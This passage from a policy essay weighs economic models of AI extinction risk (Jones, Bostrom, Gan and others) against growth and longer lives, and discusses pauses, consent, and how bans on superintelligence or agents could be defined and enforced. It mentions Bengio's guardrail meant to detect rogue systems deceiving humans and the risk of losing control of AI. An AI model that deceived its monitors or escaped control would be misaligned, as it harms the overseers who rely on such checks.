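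Defenders can reply that an agent made this way would still be safer than many current ones. People could read its goal in the code, and the predictor would add no hidden goals. This is an advantage if the owner is careful and means well. To guard against other owners, Aguirre proposes strong restrictions on what developers may release, like those on details of nuclear technology. Bengio also wants political safeguards, and told CBS News that models can leak and that others can copy their methods. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports his view that even a safe method needs strong governance because it could fall into the wrong hands.

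### Competing with the companies that build agents

Scientist AI would also have to be good enough for people to choose it. Bengio believes that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero started with about $30 million, while Anthropic raised roughly 2,700 times as much when it listed its shares. LawZero planned to demonstrate the method on a smaller scale, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a system as large as the leading ones.

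The method might be fairly easy for those companies to adopt. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said making an AI honest requires changes to its training objective, so a developer might be able to keep much of its existing technology. Companies also have commercial reasons to want a trustworthy check on their agents. Patriquin reports that major insurers have been reluctant to cover losses caused by AI. But according to Infobae, Bengio sees most leading laboratories still choosing agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, says critics doubt the design would be as sound in practice as on paper. They also think it could arrive too late to matter, because the most capable models are improving so quickly and are so expensive to match.

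A guardrail has an economic advantage over a human reviewer because it could approve thousands of actions while a person was still reading the first. However, a system that acts whenever its guardrail allows is an agent, because no person approves each step. The version of Scientist AI most likely to sell would therefore make agents safer without replacing them.

Bengio's research is moving in the same direction. According to Wiblin, Bengio now believes the honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, and LawZero says it is working on such extensions. If he is right, companies could have much of the speed of agents with less of the danger, and governments would have less reason to ban agents made this way. Governments would also have to distinguish these agents from ones built on ordinary models, which might look the same to a customer.

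## How much extinction risk would faster growth justify?

Even a carefully designed agent would carry some risk, so the case for allowing it depends on how much risk its benefits could justify. Sytsma's RAND estimate doesn't cover this question because the agents in it never cause a catastrophe. Charles Jones weighs the benefits against the risk in *The A.I. Dilemma* (a 2023 working paper, published in a journal in 2024). He calculates how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all.

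### When to switch off the AI

Jones imagines a planner who decides once how many years, T, to run the AI. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries a risk δ (delta) of killing everyone. If consumption per person starts at c₀, then:

consumption of the survivors = c₀ × e^(gT)

probability of survival = e^(−δT)

To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount every year forever. The planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the value of living at that level of consumption, with death valued at zero.

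One more year of AI adds g to everyone's consumption but brings a probability δ of losing everything that makes life worth living. Jones compares the two by measuring the value of a year of life in years of consumption, v. Typical American estimates value a year of life at about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. An extra year of AI therefore has an expected cost of δ × v and a benefit of g. Both apply to every person in every future year, so the size of the population and the discount rate cancel out. The planner keeps the AI running while δ × v is less than g, and stops when:

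v = g / δ

Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. A planner stops using the AI when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. That value starts at 6 years and rises as people get richer, because each dollar matters less to them and they would give up more dollars to stay alive.

How quickly v rises with consumption depends on risk aversion, γ. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, Jones's formula gives v = 6 + ln c for γ = 1 and v = 7c − 1 for γ = 2. For v to reach 10, consumption has to grow 55-fold if γ = 1, but only by 57% if γ = 2. The table shows the planner's best choice at a 1% yearly risk.

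| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

A planner with γ = 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. But if the yearly risk is 2%, g / δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner would never switch the AI on at any of these values of γ. The dividing line is a yearly risk of about 1.7%.

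Jones admits that his two risk figures are "completely made up". He also chose a very high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt; the American economy has grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years. If AI brought 5% growth, the planner would refuse even the 1% risk. The model is therefore more useful for showing which beliefs would justify running AI for 40 years, or for four; it is not evidence that doing so would be right.

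Jones also points out that poorer people have more to gain from the gamble. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% in exchange for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would refuse anything above 0.8%. Poor countries would therefore give up more under a worldwide ban, if the gains from AI would have reached them.

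### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

Economists use "utility" for the value a person gets from consumption. With γ = 2, Jones's formula for the utility of a year of life is 7 − 1/c. At today's consumption (c = 1), this equals 6. It rises to 6.9 if people become ten times richer, but it can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would raise utility by only a sixth. If the alternative were to stay at today's consumption forever, infinite wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction, or about 14%.

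With γ = 1, utility is 6 + ln c, which has no upper limit. Infinite wealth then has infinite value, so the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses values of γ above 1.

Jones uses a second model to test the effect of extreme wealth. In this model, society either adopts AI permanently or never uses it, and adopting it carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. He finds the cutoff, the largest risk at which adopting AI is still worthwhile. He does this for AI that raises growth to 10% a year and for AI that causes a "singularity", meaning that consumption immediately becomes infinite.

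| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth and half the mortality | Singularity and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

For γ = 2, the highest extinction risk that a singularity would justify is 7.1%, half the 14% in the simpler gamble. The limit is lower because ordinary growth would by itself deliver about half of the discounted benefit of becoming infinitely rich. At γ = 3, the limit falls to 2.6%. Justifying a much larger gamble on economic grounds therefore means arguing for a γ close to 1 or showing that AI would bring benefits other than wealth.

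### Longer lives raise the limit

Health gains could justify accepting more risk. If AI halved the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy in the model would double from 100 years to 200. For γ = 2 and 10% growth, the risk cutoff would rise from 4.9% to 29%. An extra year of life doesn't lose value the way an extra dollar does, and Jones describes lower mortality and existential risk as measured in the same units.

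Lower mortality accounts for most of this jump, and faster growth for the rest. The model discounts future utility by 2% a year, 1% for impatience (net of births) and 1% for mortality. Halving mortality lowers the total to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of future utility worth a third more. A one-in-four chance of extinction would exactly cancel that gain, since three-quarters of four-thirds is one.

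Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the cutoff. Without health gains, a planner who discounts the future less will accept less risk, because extinction destroys more of what they value. When Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, the singularity cutoff for γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. With mortality halved, however, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. Part of the 91% comes from population growth, since Jones keeps the birth rate constant while fewer people die. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

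These results depend on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Each individual has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. But extinction also ends everything humanity might have done later, and Jones accepts that people who consider it worse for that reason may want lower cutoffs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has also argued for AI based on the hope of longer lives.

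The health result also needs adjusting before it can be applied to agents, because Jones compares AI with no AI, whereas supporters of a ban on agents would keep tools. If tools alone could halve mortality, the cutoff in Jones's formula for adding agents that raise growth to 10% would be 4.3% for γ = 2, instead of 29%. If tools delivered half of the reduction in mortality and agents the other half, the cutoff would be about 18%. The medical argument for taking a large risk on agents is therefore only as strong as the evidence that they could cure diseases that people could not cure with the help of systems like AlphaFold.

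That evidence could easily decide the matter, because common estimates of the risk lie between the cutoffs. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. These estimates are guesses about a technology that nobody has built. For γ = 2 and 10% growth, a risk of either 5% or 10% is too high if agents bring only wealth, but well within the limit if agents alone double the length of life.

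### Ordinary growth and the option to wait

Jones's first model probably makes the planner too willing to run AI, because growth stops forever once the planner switches it off. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an online extension of the paper, lets the economy grow by 2% a year without AI. With γ just above 1, 10% growth from AI and a 1% yearly extinction risk, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk from about 31% to 14%.

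Ordinary growth of 2% a year shrinks AI's advantage from ten percentage points to eight, and it also means that extinction would destroy a richer future. For γ = 2, these two effects make the planner refuse the AI altogether at the same AI growth rate and extinction risk, unless the planner discounts the future by more than about 7% a year. The effects matter much less if AI brings 30% growth, because 2% is small by comparison.

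Houlden also lets the planner wait six months before running an AI that brings 30% growth. The delay lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In the best case, where utility has no low ceiling, the delay increases the value of the future by 3.27%. In other cases it reduces that value by around 0.4% because the growth comes later.

The more cautious planners gain less from this pause, probably because they would run the AI only briefly anyway. In Jones's first model, a planner with γ = 2 would run this faster-growing AI for about five years at a total risk of about 5%, so cutting the yearly risk by a tenth lowers the total by only half a percentage point.

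A longer wait can achieve more if the risk keeps falling. If a yearly risk of 1% fell by about 10% a year, it would reach 0.6% after five years and 0.27% after thirteen. Houlden originally found no such pause worthwhile in many cases, but reported in August 2025 that a coding error had hidden better options. With the error corrected, pausing is worthwhile in more cases.

Houlden assumes that the risk falls during a pause, but acknowledges that this will happen only if people use the time for safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models that research explicitly. In the model, a company divides its computing power between serving customers, building more capable models and making them safer. At full speed, going from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive work takes 18 months, with a 75% risk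 of permanently losing control of AI along the way.

In Gan's alternative, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path, finishing no more than a year late. The risk falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two. The loss is fairly small because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario. After a year's wait, the company can repeat its original research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the difference for more safety work.

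By Jones's standard, that year could change the decision. A 75% risk of extinction is far above every cutoff for γ = 2 or 3. An 8% risk is too high if AI brings only wealth, but acceptable if it also halves mortality. This comparison is approximate because losing control of AI need not mean extinction. Gan's figures come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If it provides less than about 57% of what Gan assumes, no plan can keep the monthly risk near 1% and also finish within a year of the original date.

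### Slow adoption as a way to learn

Waiting can also show whether a technology is dangerous. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) describe an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might cause a disaster, and if it does, some of the industries that adopted it will be unable to switch back.

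An industry should adopt the new technology when its immediate yearly gain is larger than the expected loss:

yearly gain > μ × λ × η × loss

Here μ (mu) is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ (lambda) is the yearly rate at which a disaster would strike if it is, and η (eta) is the probability that the industry couldn't switch back. The loss covers all later damage and lost output.

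Suppose μ is 20%, λ is 10% and η is 50%, and the new technology would immediately raise an industry's output by 10%. The expected yearly loss is 1% of the total loss from a disaster, so the industry should adopt only if that total is less than ten years' output. If ten years pass without a disaster, Bayes' rule lowers μ to about 8%, and any industry that would lose less than about 24 years' output should adopt. The industries with the least to lose should therefore adopt first, and others should follow as the estimated risk falls. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should usually start slowly and then accelerate.

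In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly. They assume that a more powerful technology does more harm if it goes wrong. Rapid growth also places most of the benefits in the future, where a short delay hardly reduces them. In Jones's model, faster growth instead justifies running AI for longer, because he holds the risk fixed as growth rises. The high value of agents is therefore a reason to build them quickly only if more valuable agents are not also more dangerous.

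This argument for patience works best for harms that people can detect and survive, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. It works less well for extinction, because nobody could learn from it afterward. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same rate no matter how little it uses the technology. If an agent's worst faults appear only after companies adopt it widely, years of cautious use may teach people very little.

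Acemoglu and Lensman also show that a different tax for each industry could fully correct companies' tendency to ignore harm to others. Where governments can't set such taxes, banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen may still do some good. This supports a temporary ban on agents in certain uses, rather than a permanent ban on all of them.

Competition can make companies even less cautious. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, once the market is large enough, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Profit-seeking companies may therefore accept a risk that Jones's planner would refuse.

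### Paying to reduce the risk

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and considers how much society should spend to make it safer. He notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of those it infected, and that many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when setting safety policy. By that measure, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, that amount would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, and the calculation gives no weight to future generations.

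However, it assumes that the money would remove the whole risk. In the baseline case of Jones's full model, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average recommendation was 8.1% of GDP a year. In a third of them, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or the spending didn't work well enough.

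These recommendations appear to be much too high for the benefits Jones assumes. His baseline implies that spending a full year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but it would cost $85,000. The recommendations seem to be so high because the model includes ten years of protection but only one year of cost. Under the same assumptions about effectiveness, even the first dollar would be worth spending only if the initial risk were above about 2.5%. Large spending may still be justified, because the median estimates in the survey of AI researchers are higher than that.

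A much smaller proposal is easier to defend. In slides from August 2025, Jones suggests that the United States could easily justify spending $100 billion a year, or a third of 1% of its GDP. At about $280 per person, a year's spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by about 3 in 100,000. Nobody knows whether it would, but the required effect is small enough that the proposal doesn't depend on an extreme estimate of the danger.

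Jones lists slowing down and concentrating on narrow AI, for example in medical research, among the possible ways to reduce the risk. With each life valued at $10 million, keeping to tool AI would be worth Sytsma's estimated cost if it lowered the risk of extinction by between 1 and 2.4 percentage points.

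## Do longer lives justify a larger risk?

Jones found that AI would justify much more risk if it also halved the death rate. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) considers AI that would prevent almost all deaths from aging and disease. He counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might live later.

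Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers do. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die fairly soon. He argues that a world without superintelligence isn't safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day.

### From 40 years to 1,400

Bostrom estimates that the average person alive today has about 40 years left. He assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

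Suppose that launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x and otherwise brings these long lives. It raises average life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If success brought 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would rise to 67% if each of those 60 years were twice as good as a year of life today.

Bostrom has told critics that the 97% figure shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. One reason the two differ is that people may care less about years in the distant future. If a planner discounts future years at a rate ρ (rho) and people die at a constant yearly rate m, a person's remaining life is worth 1 / (m + ρ) years. At a discount rate of 3%, the 1,400-year life is worth about 33 years and the 40-year life about 18. The risk limit then falls from 97% to 44%.

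People may also value an extra decade less if they already expect to live for centuries. As Bostrom notes, few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He models this as risk aversion over years of life instead of consumption, and sets γ at 0.26, a typical value from health economics. Doubling the value of someone's remaining years then makes them only about 1.67 times as well off, so they would refuse the coin flip.

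### Launch now or wait?

So far the choice has been between launching immediately and never launching. If safety research reduces the risk over time, the planner can also wait, but some people now alive will die in the meantime.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of a safe launch from 50% to 55%, but 2.5% of people die before it happens. The average person's chance of living to see a safe launch still rises to about 54%, so waiting is worthwhile. If the risk starts at 10%, a year's wait raises the chance of a safe launch only from 90% to 91%. After accounting for deaths, the average person's chance of living to see one falls to about 89%, so it is better to launch now.

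In Bostrom's basic model, the planner should launch once the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, and r is the continuous rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the planner launches when the risk of killing everyone has fallen to 19%. If the risk falls by 50% a year, the planner waits until it has fallen to 3.4%.

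The table gives some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each column after the third keeps the assumptions of the column before it and adds one.

| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Basic model | 3% discounting | Life twice as good after launch | Extra years worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | At once | 1.1 years |
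| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | At once | 29.1 years | At once | 4.4 years |
| 80% | None | At once | Never | Never | Never |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety progress is very fast, and often pointless if it is very slow. The longest delays are justified when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but still useful. Discounting lengthens many delays because it reduces the value of living into later centuries but barely changes the weight given to the danger of dying soon.

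The launch is still risky after these delays. With every assumption in the table included, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the planner waits 8.4 years and then launches at a risk of 20.6%, twice the higher median estimate in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites.

### A short pause at the end

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help with their work. He therefore treats the time before AGI separately from a pause between achieving AGI and deploying it widely.

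In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50%. Safety research lowers the risk by 5% a year in relative terms, to about 39% when AGI arrives. The rate of reduction then rises to 70% a year for about four months, which brings the risk to 27%, and falls to 25% for the next year, which brings it to 20%. After that the rate returns to 5% a year, and the planner launches after a pause of 1.3 years in total.

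In the model, a planner who could also speed up AI development would skip the first five years. The launch would come 1.3 years from now instead of 6.3, at a risk of 26% instead of 20%. The average person's chance of living to see a safe launch would rise from about 68% to 72%, because fewer people would die of other causes first. This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI, then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment.

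The gain of four percentage points comes with six more points of extinction risk. Someone who cares only about people now alive could reasonably accept that trade, but it looks poor to anyone who also wants humanity to continue. The speeds of safety research are also illustrative assumptions. If the most useful safety work needed ten years of theory before anyone built AGI, rushing to build it would remove the best opportunity to make it safe.

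Bostrom also considers safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. The planner launches earlier after good results and waits longer after bad ones. When the planner doesn't know the starting risk, testing in the five-year scenario lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. But in another scenario it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. Like the checkpoints Amodei wants, tests can help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

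### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could be worse than none. If it comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse to pause later, when a pause would do more good. Research might move to less careful developers, or into military programmes if the rules exempt national security. Better chips and algorithms might accumulate during the pause and make progress dangerously sudden once it ends. A temporary pause might also become permanent.

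The merits of a pause depend largely on who imposes it. Bostrom most favours one in which a leading developer uses its lead over rivals for extra safety work, as Anthropic did in a small way when it postponed its next training run. This needs no new enforcement agency, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. However, it would be short because the leading companies are so close together. A government could impose a longer pause, but with more danger of bureaucracy or of keeping it in place too long.

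An international ban with good verification could avoid some of the problems with national exemptions. But Bostrom thinks it would be the kind of ban most likely to become permanent, since development could not continue in any country, and the system enforcing it might become oppressive. He is more open to a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

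A pause could plausibly fail in these ways, but he doesn't estimate how likely any of them is or model their effects. He also acknowledges that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might increase funding for safety research. The warnings are therefore much more useful as a guide to designing a pause than as evidence against having one.

### Leaving out future generations

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) takes the impersonal view and reaches a very different conclusion, that very long delays are justified if they make humanity even slightly more likely to survive. If humanity could spread through space and survive for billions of years, each year of delay would lose an enormous number of possible lives, but only a tiny fraction of those that extinction would lose. If the future could last a billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would make up for a ten-million-year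 delay.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the change of focus alarming. He accepts that the new paper states its limits openly but thinks this is an inadequate defence. Bostrom chose to publish the case for existing people first and leave the impersonal analysis for later work, which might come too late to influence anyone. Häggström worries that policymakers will treat the calculations as advice.

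Bostrom has replied to similar criticism that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct on its own. He thinks it may be one part of a sensible moral outlook, so its implications are worth working out. He also argues that it describes real political decisions better than the impersonal view does, because governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might exist thousands of years from now.

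That is probably true, but caring less about future people doesn't mean caring nothing about them, and even modest concern can change the answer a lot. In the basic model, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date for existing people is 9.4 years away, at a risk of 19%. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect later generations, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk would fall to about 6%. Nearly a fifth of the people alive today would die during the extra wait. But few parents would gamble with their grandchildren's existence to improve their own odds a little.

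### Will the medicine work?

The largest numbers depend on superintelligence nearly eliminating death from age and disease. Bostrom considers a life expectancy of 1,400 years conservative, because such a system might also prevent many accidents and suicides. But the estimate is cautious only if the system succeeds completely, and even a well-aligned superintelligence might find ageing extremely hard to reverse or take decades to test the treatments.

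Suppose that, if AI doesn't kill everyone, there is a 10% chance it brings 1,400-year lives and a 90% chance it leaves life expectancy at 40 years. Life expectancy after a safe launch then averages 176 years, and the highest worthwhile risk of extinction is 77%. Discounting future years at 3% lowers that limit to about 7%. A planner who discounts the future at an ordinary rate therefore needs good evidence that the medicine will work before accepting a large risk. Improvements in the quality of life would raise the limit, but they are just as uncertain.

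Medical progress without superintelligence would also weaken the case for hurrying. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence could then make sense, because most people now alive would still expect to see it. In his five-year scenario, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate falls to its lowest level when AGI arrives.

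A critic complained that Bostrom models what a breakthrough in longevity would change but never estimates its probability. Bostrom answered that progress on longevity has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If tools like AlphaFold lead to treatments for ageing, even people who want to live for centuries will have a strong reason to wait for superintelligence.

The models also treat death as the worst outcome. A government or a small group that controlled a superintelligence could mistreat people for a very long time, and better medicine could prolong their suffering. Including that possibility would lower every limit above, by an amount nobody knows how to estimate. Bostrom points out that the models also err in the other direction, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

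### Who gains and who loses?

People can differ widely from the average. At a 3% discount rate, someone who expects to live another five years would gain from a launch at any risk up to about 87%, while the limit for someone who expects another 60 years is about 34%. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young and comfortable people.

Bostrom argues that the case for speed is stronger if society gives extra weight to the worst off, because sick and elderly people have the least to lose and can't wait for better odds. Others hold that a person who has reached about 70 has already had a full life, which would favour the young and a later launch. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up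 at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

Many people also care about their families. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom expects these concerns to roughly cancel out. This seems less convincing when the danger is extinction, because an old person who dies waiting can still hope the family will carry on.

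The calculation also assumes that everyone would receive the treatment. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy after a safe launch would still rise from 40 to 176 years. The average person would appear to gain at any risk below 77%, even though nine people in ten would face that risk and get nothing. Bostrom's paper sets aside how countries and individuals would share the benefits.

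The basic calculation, like Jones's model, treats a given chance of everyone dying as no worse than the certain death of the same share of people. A critic objected that it would therefore favour killing 97% of humanity for the benefit of the rest, which most people would find monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are equal. He added that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. Both distinctions are fair, but they also show that a rise in life expectancy can't by itself make a gamble acceptable.

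### Gambling with other people's lives

Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper ignores consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could refuse the launch of a superintelligence, which a few executives or officials might decide on for everyone. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a complete ban, so he proposes that developers at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

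One possible reply is that people haven't consented to waiting either, and some will die because of it. A majority might vote for a long delay that suits the young and healthy but deprives many older people of their only chance of a longer life. Majority support therefore wouldn't make the decision fair to everyone, but that doesn't give a company the right to choose for them.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that even a safety discovery can be harmful if developers accept more risk than is good for everyone else. Suppose it is best for humanity to launch only if the risk is below 5%, but a selfish developer would launch at any risk below 20%. If the risk is 30%, the developer doesn't launch. If researchers then publish a technique that lowers the risk to 10%, the developer launches and exposes humanity to a danger it had previously avoided.

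Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He guesses that they would find it absurd to be asked what chance they would accept.

Polls give him some support. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. People who want proof of safety are unlikely to accept a launch with a 20% risk of extinction. But the institute has an interest in the result because it campaigns for limits on superintelligence, and the answers don't show how people would weigh the risk against a much longer life.

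Many people may not want to live much longer. When the Pew Research Center asked American adults in 2013 whether they would have treatments to slow ageing and live to at least 120, 56% said no. Some of them may have imagined decades of frailty instead of the youthful health that Bostrom describes, and opinions may have changed since. A better survey would describe the health benefits and the chance that everyone dies, then ask people of different ages and in different countries what risk they would accept.

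## What would a ban forbid, and could breaches be detected?

Even if most people rejected the risk of building superintelligence, governments would need a rule that companies could follow and inspectors could check. The rule could forbid AI that outperforms people, the use of AI to act without approval, or training that takes more than a set amount of compute. A limit on capability would most directly address what people fear, but compute is by far the easiest to measure.

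The best-known call for a ban concerns capability. The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can proceed safely and keep control, and the public strongly supports development. The AI Safety Newsletter put the number of signatories at over 50,000. They include Bengio and the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose model of new technologies favours slow adoption at first.

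The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agree, or how many people in which countries would have to approve. Its signatories also interpret it differently. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying it is not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The two readings would at first have much the same effect, because nobody can yet show that superintelligence would be safe. If a company later produced its own evidence of safety, that could satisfy a safety requirement, but under a ban the company would still have to wait until scientists and the public agreed.

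### Defining superintelligence

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks superintelligence is too vague a target for a law. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate from November 2025, he imagined an AI that had solved the open problems in mathematics, sped up many sciences, and become better than anyone at programming and legal reasoning. He expects such a system by about 2030 and thinks it could exist without endangering humanity, yet a ban using a plausible legal definition of superintelligence would forbid it.

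Existing definitions support his complaint. Hardin's press release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, which might well cover Ball's harmless mathematician. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition would exclude the mathematician, but nobody could safely test whether a system met it. The draft avoids the need for such a test by presuming that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

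MIT professor Max Tegmark, Ball's opponent in the debate, replied that a law needn't define superintelligence at all. The government would list the harms society won't accept, and a company would have to convince independent experts that its system wouldn't cause them. He compared this to nuclear power, where a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can build a reactor. Ball pointed out that this would be a licensing system rather than a ban. He also doubted that it would work for general AI. Aviation regulators check parts such as turbine blades against technical standards, but an AI that can do almost anything has no obvious equivalent.

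Tegmark's answer solves the drafting problem but makes the evidence much harder to provide. Engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown because they understand how reactors fail. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for superintelligence, so a strict standard would amount to a ban for now. It would also do little to reassure a rival country, because China and the United States would each have to trust the other's experts to judge the other's companies.

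### Banning agents directly

Agents are easier to define than superintelligence, but a ban on them would be harder to enforce. The same model can suggest a correction to an online shop's tax software or install it overnight without a person's approval. An inspector in a data centre would see chips answering requests in both cases. The software and settings that determine whether a person approves each action may be on a customer's computer in another country. A programmer who clicks "yes" without reading would also look the same as one who checks each action carefully.

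AI companies already watch for some dangerous uses, such as attempts to make biological weapons. But Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how comprehensive this monitoring is. They consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work.

Aguirre would discourage dangerous agents mainly through liability. A company whose system combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be strictly liable, meaning it would pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. In some cases, individuals would face criminal charges. A system that clearly lacked one of the three properties would fall under more ordinary rules. Companies would then have a financial reason to build tools or narrow agents, and inspectors would not have to monitor how every customer used them.

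Liability works poorly for the worst outcomes. When Ball defended it as the existing protection against harmful AI, Tegmark asked whom a company would pay if everyone were extinct. Ball conceded that liability doesn't help in that case, and that even a pandemic could cost far more than the company owned. Aguirre's proposal partly addresses this by letting a judge halt clearly dangerous work before it does harm. But a court's orders mostly don't apply abroad, and he accepts that developers can usually avoid a local ban by moving.

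### A treaty based on compute

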